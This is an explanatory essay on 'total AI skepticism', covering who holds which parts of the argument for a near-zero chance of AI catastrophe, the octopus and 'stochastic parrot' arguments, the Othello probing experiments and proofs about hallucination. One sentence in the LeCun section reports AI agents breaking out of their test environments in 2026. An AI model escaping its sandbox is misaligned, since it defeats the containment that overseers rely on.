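# Total AI Skepticism and the Low Estimates of Doom It Implies

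## What the total skeptic claims, and who holds which part

Total AI skepticism is the view that today's AI is largely hype, that machines able to match people at every kind of task are a century or more away, and that the chance of an AI catastrophe is therefore close to zero. The parts of this view come from linguists, roboticists, economists and investors who often disagree with one another, and some of the people most quoted by its supporters reject its conclusion.

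### The technology and the terms

Most of the argument concerns large language models (LLMs), which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An LLM is a neural network, a large number of simple units joined in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds the results and a threshold, and squeezes the sum into a fixed range before passing it on. Rodney Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, notes that engineers had this kind of unit by 1960 and that today's models have hundreds of billions of weights. Brooks, a roboticist who entered the field as a graduate student in 1976, is one of the skeptics.

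Training sets the weights. The network predicts the next piece of a text, a program compares the prediction with the actual text, and the backpropagation algorithm traces the error back through the layers and adjusts each weight a little to reduce it. After enough repetitions, the network can give a probability for each possible continuation of a passage. Developers then usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers and on tasks with checkable solutions, such as mathematics problems or code that must pass a test. When the model writes, it picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. Companies also connect models to browsers, code editors and other tools so that the models can carry out tasks, and call the result an agent.

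Brooks concludes from this design that a model has learned which words are likely to come next, not facts about the world, so its output sounds like an answer whether or not it is accurate. A false statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Some people define AGI differently, which changes their forecasts. R&D World reported in 2026 that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, considered AGI already achieved. His example was an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and he said 100,000 such agents had no chance of building Nvidia. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, used a more demanding definition and put progress at "70 to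 80%".

P(doom) is a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction, or a collapse or loss of control from which humanity never recovers. The term started among online rationalists and reached the newspapers in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. A figure means little without a time period and a definition of doom. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who later headed research at the US AI Safety Institute, gave about 20% for human extinction as a result of building powerful AI, but about 50% for humanity damaging its future beyond repair within ten years of building it. Some people assume that someone builds superintelligence when they give their figure. That assumption matters a lot for skeptics, because a person who expects AGI in 2300 can put the risk for this century near zero and still think the eventual machine dangerous.

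### The chain of reasoning

The full argument runs through seven links.

1. Language models imitate text without understanding it.
2. So they stay unreliable, and they fail on what is new.
3. Booms of this kind end in collapse.
4. So AGI is a century or more away.
5. People can ignore, for now, the dangers that need AGI.
6. The remaining dangers do not end humanity.
7. So p(doom) is near zero.

The technology journalist Casey Newton sketched a shorter version of the argument in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* in December 2024. In Newton's telling, the skeptic reasons that language models predict rather than understand, that making them bigger brings diminishing returns, that these limits are permanent, and that investors will therefore never recover their money. A further conclusion, which Newton thought skeptics rarely state, is that superintelligence will not arrive soon,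 if ever. His version leaves out links 5 to 7, which go from when superintelligence might arrive to how much risk it poses.

Link 4 most needs outside support. A permanent flaw in language models delays AGI by a century only if no other method gets there sooner, and several of the best-known critics of these models are calling for another method or building one. A crash does not settle the date either. The linguist Emily Bender, who has no wish to defend the field, notes in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that research on practical problems such as translation and image processing continued through earlier AI winters, when funding and interest fell sharply, though often without the "AI" label.

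Someone can also reach the seventh link without the first four, just by believing that people will keep control of whatever they build.

### Who holds which link

Bender, a co-author of the 2021 paper that described language models as "stochastic parrots", holds the first link in its strongest form, that chatbots manipulate linguistic form and users imagine a mind behind the words. In an encyclopedia entry published in June 2026, she denies that "artificial intelligence" names any coherent set of technologies. She argues that protein-structure prediction, chess programs, face matching and chatbots are separate systems under one marketing label, and that "intelligence" is ill-defined even in people. She does not predict a late AGI, and on this view any date for AGI makes little sense, since nobody has specified what would arrive. She does consider existing products harmful, and much of the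 entry concerns underpaid data workers, discriminatory systems, and institutions that use software to avoid responsibility for their decisions.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, sounds like Bender on language models. In an October 2025 lecture quoted by R&D World, he called them "deeply flawed imitators" and said that AGI might not be the right goal for now. But he and Bender disagree about the brain. Marcus wrote in 2015 that it is a biological computer, and Bender cites the remark as an example of the assumption she disputes. Someone who thinks the brain computes has good reason to expect that a machine will eventually match it, and Marcus does. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* (2024), he wrote that AGI will come, "just not soon". In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he predicted that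 it would not arrive in 2026 or 2027, a much shorter period than a century.

Marcus also rejects link 5 outright. He would bet heavily that returns on language models are diminishing, but he would not bet "the entire species" on it. He thinks even a 5% chance of being wrong calls for immediate preparation, because a global treaty tends to take a decade to negotiate.

Other people give the late dates for AGI. In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), Brooks recalled answering 2200 in a survey of experts and wished he had said 2300. He also drew the inference in link 5, that if AGI is that far off, people today can say nothing sensible about its threats because it will appear in a world they cannot predict. He has softened little since. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (July 2026), he kept his forecast that before 2050 no robot will understand the existence of humans as a six-year-old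 does. Brooks comes closest to holding the whole chain, but he credits specialised coding assistants with real progress and expects language models to be useful once engineers learn to constrain them.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, reaches a median of about 2150 by a different route, arguing from economics and from the long record of impressive demonstrations that did not lead to anything near human ability. His *When will computers be smarter than humans?* dates from when GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news, so the estimate predates most of the systems now in dispute. He shares the policy half of link 5. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that AI was too far off for it to be useful to build up a field of safety research, and that concrete signs of trouble would appear before it was too late. But he expects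 AGI to have large effects, and thinks the world economy could double every few months once human-level AI is as cheap to rent as a human worker.

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist, gives the near-zero estimate. He put the risk below 0.01% in 2024, and in October 2026 *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reported no change in his view. At Sciences Po in Paris in September 2026, he called language models a dead end for human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, "les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine"* (2026). His company, AMI Labs, is working to replace them with "world models", which learn an internal representation of their surroundings and predict how it will change. This work suggests that he thinks human-like intelligence is achievable.

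LeCun is confident about safety for other reasons. In Seoul in October, he said that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity, that progress comes gradually and in many fields at once, and that proper standards would make AI development safer than building jets (Park 박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He also said that, outside mathematics and software, present systems replay knowledge that people have already accumulated. His exception for those two fields fits poorly with link 2. When AI agents broke out of their test environments in 2026, LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which developers run systems they do not yet trust (Constantin, 2026, *'I think he's completely deluded'*).

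Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, put the probability of doom at 0% in 2024. He invests in AI and is enthusiastic about it, so his estimate does not rest on the first four links. The machine-learning researcher Michael I. Jordan is somewhere between these positions. In an interview with Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, he called superintelligence a science-fiction term, though not an absurd one, and objected to such talk becoming the dominant way of discussing the technology.

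| Person | Links accepted | Where the person leaves the chain | Latest statement used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emily Bender | 1, 2 | Denies that "AI" names anything coherent, so a date for AGI has no clear meaning | June 2026 |
| Rodney Brooks | 1, 2, 4, 5; expects the hype to fade (3) | Grants real progress in coding tools; gives no p(doom) in these forecasts | August 2026 |
| Robin Hanson | 4, 5 | Expects AGI to transform the economy within years of arriving | Early 2020s |
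| Gary Marcus | 1, 2; doubts the business model (3) | Expects AGI eventually and wants preparation now | Forecasts for 2026 |
| Yann LeCun | 1 and 2 in part, 7 | Is building what he regards as a better route to human-like AI | October 2026 |
| Marc Andreessen | 7 | Invests in AI and expects it to succeed | June 2024 |
| Michael I. Jordan | 5, loosely | Objects to the "superintelligence" debate, without setting a date | October 2026 |

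The table also doesn't show an open disagreement between Marcus and LeCun. Marcus wrote that skeptics like himself document risks and criticise people who play them down, and he named LeCun as one of those people. Anyone who combines Marcus's view of language models with LeCun's view of extinction is therefore relying on two people who disagree about how worried to be.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

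In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a position that readers can easily mistake for total skepticism. They accept that AI is powerful and will matter a great deal, but they expect its effects to spread over decades, as electricity's did, because organisations are slow to change how they work. In *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* (2024), Benjamin Riley, a writer on AI and education, placed the pair in a "Princeton School". According to Riley, its members like AI, doubt that it will kill everyone, and want governments to gather evidence and regulate it like other technologies.

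Their claim concerns the delay between an ability and its effects. Brooks, who also doubts the ability itself, has made a similar argument. He estimated in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026) that software typically takes twenty years or more to spread at scale, even though copies cost nothing to make, and that the technologies that reshaped the world economy each needed over fifty years of large-scale use. If a model proved able to reason about new problems, that would weaken links 1 and 2 but not this argument.

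Evidence of fast adoption would weaken the slow-adoption view. That evidence was already mixed in 2024, when ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users two years after its launch. People can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, but a hospital or an insurer has to deal with contracts, liability and staff habits to rebuild its work around one. Hanson's forecast conflicts more directly with the slow-adoption view. He expects the five years after cheap human-level AI to change the world more than the previous three hundred did, because he thinks factories run by AI could build more factories without waiting for people. So even the two forecasters with the longest dates disagree about how much time society would have to adjust.

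### Newton's two camps

Newton's 2024 essay reconstructed the skeptic's reasoning and also criticized it. He divided critics of AI into those who think it is "fake and sucks" and those who think it is "real and dangerous", and put himself in the second camp. He complained that the first camp dwells on what models cannot do while that list keeps shrinking, and noted that GPT-4 correctly answered the prompts Marcus had used to expose earlier models' failures. He also thought the first camp's attitude left people unprepared. In an interview about attackers' use of generative AI, Amazon's chief security officer had reported that hacking attempts against the company rose from about 100 million a day to 750 million within six or seven months.

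The skeptics objected loudly to Newton's two camps. Marcus answered that developers may have trained the newer models on his published examples. He also called the division a false dichotomy, because a system that is blind to facts can still produce propaganda or help select military targets. Riley sorted the skeptics into eight groups and gave Marcus his own entry because he fits several of them. Riley found that only one group, journalists hostile to Silicon Valley whom he labelled neo-Luddites, came close to the "fake and sucks" description. Newton had conceded in his essay that Marcus does not quite say AI is "fake and sucks". These replies show that the two camps do not accurately describe what particular people believe.

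The complaint that skeptics ignore progress is stronger. In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate* (2024), Karpf conceded that skeptics can seem to keep moving their criticism, from text to images to video, without admitting how fast the systems improve. He replied that AI's promoters had missed plenty of forecasts too, and that their errors deserve more scrutiny because the promoters have money and power behind them. That is a fair point, but the promoters' failed forecasts don't make the skeptics' forecasts any better.

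Karpf's larger point was that AI is dangerous because it does not work as advertised. His example was ShotSpotter, a system of microphones that locates gunfire. Police departments spent millions on it, and a New York audit later found that it wasted officers' time. Karpf wrote that its errors hurt the public because governments had bought it, and that some people faced harassment by the police. Many skeptics therefore take links 1 and 2 as grounds for alarm, while the total skeptic uses them to begin an argument for calm. The total skeptic then has to show separately, at link 6, that unreliable machines in important places cannot do damage on the largest scale.

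## The argument that language models repeat text without understanding it

The total skeptic's chain of reasoning starts with the claim that a system cannot learn what language means from text alone. The fullest defence of this claim is *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), a 2020 conference paper by Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, a later contribution to the debate, the dispute began with a blog post and a long Twitter argument in 2018, and Bender and Koller's paper won a prize at the field's main conference. The paper used BERT and GPT-2 as examples, both small by today's standards, but its argument applies to models of any size.

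### Meaning as a link between words and the world

Bender and Koller begin by defining form as any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page or the bytes of a text file, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. They write meaning as M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, the things people want to achieve by speaking. M contains every pair (e, i) in which a speaker can use the expression e to evoke the intent i, and understanding e means recovering i from it. To understand "Open the window!", a listener has to know what the words conventionally mean in English, then use the situation and guesses about the speaker to work out which window the speaker wants open.

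The argument then takes four steps.

1. Understanding a language means being able to get from its expressions to things outside language.
2. A language model is a system whose only training task is to predict text.
3. Text contains the expressions but not the intents or the objects, so it gives too little information to learn the relation between them.
4. So a pure language model cannot learn meaning, whatever its design and however much it reads.

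Most of the dispute is about step 3, which Bender and Koller support with two smaller cases. In the first, a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub but never sees a program run. They define a program's meaning as the function from its inputs to its outputs. It would be unfair to ask this model to run a program, because nothing in its training showed what programs do. In the second, a model trains on English text and a separate set of photographs, with nothing connecting the two. It would be just as unfair to ask this model how many dogs in a picture are jumping.

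They also point to children, who do not learn a language just by overhearing it. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German. Infants in English-speaking homes learned to distinguish Mandarin speech sounds from a person who interacted with them, but not from Mandarin television or radio. These findings are good evidence about how people learn, but much weaker evidence about a network that reads more text than a person could in many lifetimes.

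### The octopus test

In the paper's famous thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and over time it learns to predict how B will answer A. Then it gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

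Small talk goes well, because A only expects the sort of thing B usually says. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus has never seen a coconut or a rope. At best it can notice that B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!" and send that. A may be satisfied with the reply, but only because she supplies its meaning herself. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. The octopus has no idea what she is talking about, and it would fail the test here if the bear didn't eat A before she noticed the deception.

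Bender and Koller gave the same emergency to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. One of its answers was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. They also asked it five times to complete "Three plus five equals". It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once drifted into a story without giving a number. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM".

One objection is that the octopus had too little to read. Two islanders' messages contain hardly anything about ropes or bears, while the web is full of building instructions and survival guides. Bender and Koller anticipated this objection and argued that the amount of text is irrelevant. They reasoned that people keep forming new intentions about a changing world, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies.

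But a predictor that lacks meaning in their sense could still learn a compact model of whatever produces the text, and use it to work out replies to new messages instead of relying on memorised ones. Researchers have tested whether training on prediction produces such models.

### "Stochastic parrots"

A year later, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) summed up the argument in the phrase "stochastic parrot". It described a language model as a system that haphazardly stitches together pieces of language from its training data, according to the probabilities of how they combine but "without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means involving chance. Most of the paper was about other problems: the energy and money used in training, huge undocumented datasets that overrepresent dominant views, and harms such as abusive output, cheap extremist propaganda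 and leaks of personal data.

The passage on parrots is partly about readers, who imagine a mind behind a text even when it has no writer. In her 2026 encyclopedia entry, Bender illustrates this habit with ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s. ELIZA followed simple rules, turning "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum expected anyone who saw the rules to realise that the program understood nothing. But his secretary asked him to leave the room so that he would not see her conversations with it.

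People would imagine a mind behind fluent text whether or not the chatbot that wrote it understood anything. This is a good reason to distrust their impressions of a chatbot, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot understands what it writes.

Experiments also supported the skeptics. Bender and Koller cite a test of argument comprehension on which BERT did surprisingly well. Its score fell to chance once researchers added negated versions of the questions, so that particular words no longer gave away the answers. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, BERT relied on overlapping words and scored well below chance on examples where this shortcut gave the wrong answer. These results showed that a high score does not prove comprehension, but not that every later model would depend on the same tricks.

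As a further reason for their description, Bender and colleagues wrote in the 2021 paper that a language model's text has no basis in an intent to communicate, a model of the world or a model of the reader's mind. They argued that it could not have one because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. This is a reason to doubt the intent and the model of the reader, but only a weak reason to doubt the model of the world, because a network might still need to represent how things are arranged to predict what people write about them.

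Restating her position in May 2026, Bender said that "stochastic parrot" is a description, not an argument or a testable hypothesis. The word "stochastic" allows for new combinations, so a model that writes a new sentence is not a counterexample. She also accepted that models trained on images and text together may understand in a thin sense. These clarifications make the phrase easier to defend but less useful to the total skeptic, because if no test could count against the description, it cannot be used to predict which tasks a model will fail.

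In the encyclopedia entry, Bender goes further and suggests that when a model seems to reason, it may only be producing likely next words, which the people testing it may be interpreting as reasoning. She argues that claims of ability remain unsupported until someone has a theory of how the system gets its answers. That is a reasonable demand, and researchers have to look inside the network to meet it because high scores alone are not enough.

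### Adding without being taught to add

The prediction about arithmetic was already wrong by the time of the conference in July 2020. In May, OpenAI had released results for GPT-3, a much larger model trained only to predict text. Given a few worked examples in the prompt, it answered every two-digit addition problem correctly, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). It got 80.2% of three-digit problems right, but only about a quarter of four-digit problems and a tenth of five-digit ones.

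To check whether GPT-3 had simply memorised the answers, the researchers searched its training data for the 2,000 three-digit additions in the test and found 17. Many of its wrong answers came from failing to carry a one, which looks more like a mistake in calculating than a failure to recall an answer. Size made a large difference. A version with 13 billion weights, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, solved two-digit problems only about half the time.

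Later models do better with fewer weights. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that four open models with no instruction tuning or special training in arithmetic got between 98.5% and 100% of simple additions right.

The methods language models use for arithmetic can still be patchy. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) reports that Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, did not learn general rules for addition. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) cites a finding by Razeghi and colleagues that models calculate much better with numbers that appear often in their training data, which suggests some memorisation. Skeptics can fairly cite these weaknesses, but they are much less severe than an inability to add three and five.

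Bender and Koller treated arithmetic as an external world that a model must connect to words. But most sums that people write down follow the rules of addition, so a network that has to predict how thousands of different sums end can reduce its errors by learning some of those rules, even if it never sees objects being counted.

### A network that learned the Othello board

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) set up a harder case than addition. They used the board game Othello, so they knew exactly what world the text described. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip several discs, so a list of moves does not directly show who holds which square.

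The researchers trained a small, eight-layer GPT-style network on such lists. Its vocabulary had 60 "words", one for each square where a player can place a disc. Nobody gave it the rules or a picture of the board, or told it that C4 lies next to B4. Its only task was to predict the next move. The researchers trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on a much smaller collection of championship games.

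On games outside its training data, the version trained on random games chose an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, the researchers removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games. A new network trained on the remaining games had an error rate of 0.02%, although it had never seen the test games.

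To find out how the network did this, Li and colleagues used probes. A probe is a small separate program trained to predict some fact from a network's activations, the numbers that its layers compute. These probes predicted whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong, while a slightly more complex probe got only 1.7% wrong at the seventh layer. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained network, so the probe was not computing the board by itself.

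Still, a network might contain information that it never uses. The researchers therefore changed the board inside the network and watched what it did. They picked a square and nudged the activations until the probe reported a different state for it, such as black instead of white. Each nudge followed the rule

x′ = x − α · ∂L/∂x

where x is the set of activations, L measures how far the probe's reading is from the altered board, and α sets the size of the step. The list of moves stayed the same. If the network chose its moves by using this internal board, its predictions should now fit the altered position.

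The network's predictions changed to match the altered boards. Li and colleagues tested 1,000 altered boards that could occur in legal play and 1,000 that could not. For each board, they counted the illegal moves the network predicted and the legal moves it missed. It averaged 0.12 errors on the possible boards and 0.06 on the impossible ones. Its original predictions, checked against the same altered boards, averaged 2.68 and 2.59 errors. The impossible boards are especially strong evidence that the network was not repeating memorized continuations, because no game in the training data could have led to them.

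Other researchers have since extended the result. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports linear representations of the board in the same network. This matters because a linear probe is too simple to compute much of the board state itself. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy and found that the models had learned similar features.

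The experiment is strong evidence against the broadest version of step 3. The network built a representation of the board position from transcripts that contained only the names of squares. But the moves in Othello determine the board completely, while an English sentence leaves most of the world unspecified, and Li and colleagues did not settle how far the result applies to natural language. Bender and Koller could also correctly say that the network's "board" is a pattern of numbers with no connection to actual discs on a table, though the network played legally without that connection.

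### Choosing the rhyme first

Evidence from working chatbots is less clear-cut. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found an internal step that represented "Texas" before it reached "Austin", and they could manipulate that step. They also found that the model identified possible rhymes before starting a line of poetry, and that these shaped the line.

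In May 2026 another Anthropic team repeated the poetry experiment on a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two more copies of the model. One learned to describe the model's activations in English, and the other learned to reconstruct the activations from the description. Training rewarded descriptions that allowed an accurate reconstruction.

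The prompt was the first line of a couplet, about a man who sees a carrot and has to "grab it". The model usually ended the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the description already mentioned a rabbit and the rhyme "habit". The researchers then changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations at the line break. When the added difference was large enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

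The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". The descriptions also sometimes contain false details about the text the model is reading, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for recurring themes rather than trusting every statement. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) warn more generally, in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, that findings about the insides of models often fail to generalise and that researchers often draw stronger causal conclusions than their evidence allows. An experiment that edits activations can show how the edit changes a model's behaviour on average over a set of prompts, but usually not what the model would have done with a particular prompt under an edit that nobody tried.

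Even the cautious reading fits poorly with the word "haphazardly", because something in the network at the line break affects a rhyme several words later. Outputting one word at a time doesn't mean that the model prepares only one word at a time. None of this shows that Claude wants to tell anyone about a rabbit, so it doesn't answer the point about communicative intent.

### Training on more than text

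The 2020 argument applies to systems that learn only by predicting text, so it leaves out the later training on ratings and checkable tasks. On a coding task, the model writes many programs and a computer tests each one. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the choices behind the successful programs more likely. In text prediction, a model scores well by matching what somebody wrote, but here its score depends on whether the program works, so it can succeed with a solution that nobody has written.

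Colleagues had pointed out to Bender and Koller that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, short programs that specify what output other code should give for a particular input. Bender and Koller agreed that a system could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from these tests if its developers had equipped it to identify and interpret them. They called this partial grounding, meaning a partial connection between the language and what it is about. A model whose training includes running its own code gets a more direct version of this connection, which the model in the Java example lacked.

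They also thought a system might learn more of what language means from photographs paired with text, or from dialogues with a record of whether the communication succeeded. Many chatbots now train on images, and people's ratings of their answers are a crude record of success. They never meant their 2020 argument to rule out understanding in systems like these.

A skeptic can answer that running code connects a model only to code, and that raters reward whatever pleases them. Models do still hallucinate, as one would expect if their connection to the world is patchy. But showing where that connection fails takes evidence, which the argument from form alone cannot provide.

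### Meaning from relations among words

There is also a philosophical objection to step 1. Some philosophers hold that a word's meaning lies largely in its relations to other words and in the conclusions it lets people draw. Nobody can point to a prime number or to next Tuesday, so people learn such words mostly through other words. Even colour words have relations that a person blind from birth can learn, such as that orange is between red and yellow and that scarlet is a kind of red.

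Text seems to preserve some of this structure. Li and colleagues describe work by Abdou and colleagues (2021), who found a geometric connection between BERT's activations and a standard three-dimensional map of colours. If so, a model may learn from text how a whole set of concepts fits together, and then need only a few direct links to the world to settle what the concepts refer to.

Bender and Koller accept that networks learn which words are similar, but they call this a weak reflection of meaning, because similarities between words do not connect any word to the thing it names. They borrow an example from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in which someone who speaks no Chinese cannot learn the meanings of Chinese words from a dictionary written only in Chinese. They also deny that the slogan "meaning is use" supports language models, because they take "use" to mean what people do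 with words in the world, not where the words appear in a collection of text.

The dictionary example is persuasive if meaning has to include reference. Someone could know everything in the dictionary and still be unable to pick the right fruit from a bowl. But it depends on the definition in step 1, which Bender and Koller acknowledge is a working definition. No experiment on a language model can show which definition is correct.

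### From "does not understand" to "cannot do"

Even if Bender is right that no language model understands anything, this limits what AI can do only if some tasks are impossible without understanding. The total skeptic needs that to be true of every task that is supposed to stay out of AI's reach, or of at least one task that an AGI must be able to do.

Bender and Koller openly state their premise that helping A with the bear requires an accurate mapping between words and real objects. They also claim that a system with only form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. These claims can be tested against evidence, so their position is more than a matter of definition, but their claim about addition turned out to be wrong.

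Their treatment of translation shows how the claim about meaning can survive such failures. By 2020 some systems had learned to translate between two languages from separate collections of text, without any paired translations. Bender and Koller wrote that if these systems became as accurate as ones trained on paired translations, that would seem to contradict their conclusion. They added that one could instead conclude that accurate translation does not require understanding. That may be right, but a skeptic who says the same after each new success will never have to give up the claim about meaning, and so can't use it to predict what a system will fail to do.

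In his Chinese Room argument of 1980, the best-known argument against machine understanding, the philosopher John Searle separated the question of whether a machine understands from the question of how well it performs. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering questions in Chinese perfectly by following a library of rules. From outside, the room seems to understand Chinese, but Searle argued that nothing in it does.

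The 2026 encyclopedia entry gives a narrower version of the premise. To translate "The police denied the protestors a permit because they feared violence" into French, a system has to know who "they" refers to, because the French pronoun depends on it. If "feared" becomes "advocated", "they" probably refers to the protestors instead of the police. Bender accepts that a system can approximate the right choice from patterns in text, but holds that the general case requires social knowledge and an understanding of the text. The practical question is how good the approximation can get, and error rates on unusual sentences would help answer it in a way that a definition of meaning would not.

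Software can also cause harm without understanding the text it processes. Bender and colleagues recount how Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after automatic translation turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew. Similarly, AI systems proved long-open conjectures in 2026 without anyone first settling whether they understand mathematics. To get a forecast from the claim that language models lack understanding, the total skeptic also needs a claim about performance, such as that these systems fail on problems unlike those in their training data.

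## Hallucination: causes, rates and whether it can be removed

One such claim about performance is that every language model will keep making things up, however large it gets, because the method itself produces false output. Yann LeCun told a seminar at New York University that these models "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc.", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. If he is right, nobody can trust a language model with anything important or leave one to work alone for long.

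A proof that a model's errors cannot reach zero is only the start of the skeptic's case, because it holds whether the model is wrong once in a million answers or half the time. It matters more how often errors happen, whether the model can decline to answer instead, and whether one mistake ruins a long task.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that predicting text well leads a language model to make some false statements, even if its training text contains no errors. Their example is the claim that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday, which a reader can't check by applying any rule. They call such facts arbitrary, unlike systematic facts such as 572 being less than 120,523, which a model can get right by learning how numbers work.

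The proof depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated, in Kalai and Vempala's sense, if the statements it gives a certain probability appear in real text about that often. Training on prediction pushes a model towards calibration, because correcting a consistent mismatch between its probabilities and the actual frequencies would improve its predictions.

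Real text regularly contains facts that were not in a model's training data. Alan Turing devised a simple estimate of how often this happens, which is the share of the facts seen so far that have appeared exactly once. If half the lunches described in a million training posts appear in only one post, about half the lunches in the next batch will be new. About half of a calibrated model's output must therefore describe lunches that were not in its training data. The model has no way to distinguish which of these happened, and plausible lunches that nobody ate vastly outnumber the real ones, so nearly all of that half is false.

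In its simplest form, the bound is

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 · F/H − 7/√n

where M is the share of training facts that appear exactly once, F is the number of true facts of this kind, H is the number of plausible falsehoods, and n is the number of training documents. It holds with at least 99% probability, provided that the unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true. With a million posts, the last term is 7/1,000, or 0.7%. H is so large for lunches that the term before it almost vanishes. If M is 50%, a perfectly calibrated model must invent at least 49.3% of the lunches it describes.

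That number covers only one kind of fact. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about arithmetic, or about things that the training text mentions repeatedly, such as the titles of published books and articles. They also warned against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, because developers can trade some calibration for fewer falsehoods. OpenAI's later training of GPT-4 made it less calibrated, for instance. Miao and Kearns tested the trade-off in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). They deliberately made models less calibrated, so that more probability went to well-learned facts, and the models hallucinated less.

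The skeptic has a stronger case that simply training a bigger predictor on more of the web is unlikely to cure hallucination. More text would remove the problem only if facts stopped appearing just once, and Kalai and Vempala point out that in many kinds of data a constant share of items appears once no matter how much anyone collects. *Innovation* (2026) notes that the bound becomes uninformative when the training text is large enough compared with the number of unseen statements, but the paper also derives further lower bounds.

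### A theorem about every computer program

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves a result that sounds much stronger, that hallucination cannot be eliminated. The proof uses a function f that gives the one correct output for every possible prompt. A model hallucinates if, however much it is trained, its output differs from f's on at least one prompt.

The proof uses diagonalisation, the method by which Georg Cantor showed that some infinite sets are larger than others. It numbers all the models, in every state of training, and then builds f one prompt at a time. For prompt 1, f gives any output that differs from model 1's, for prompt 2 any output that differs from model 2's, and so on, so every model gets at least one prompt wrong. Xu and colleagues then adjust the construction so that f's output for prompt n differs from the outputs of models 1 to n, which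 means each model gets infinitely many prompts wrong.

The mathematics is sound, but f is constructed specifically to contradict the models on the list. The theorem shows that such a function exists for any model, but not that the function has anything to do with medicine, law or history. The proof doesn't depend on how a model works, so it applies to every computer program that always produces an output, including the "world models" with which LeCun hopes to replace language models. It therefore gives no reason to prefer a different kind of machine.

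A model can make infinitely many errors and still make them rarely. There are infinitely many perfect squares, for example, but only 1,000 of them among the first million whole numbers. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the theorem and argues similarly that the errors can become too rare to matter.

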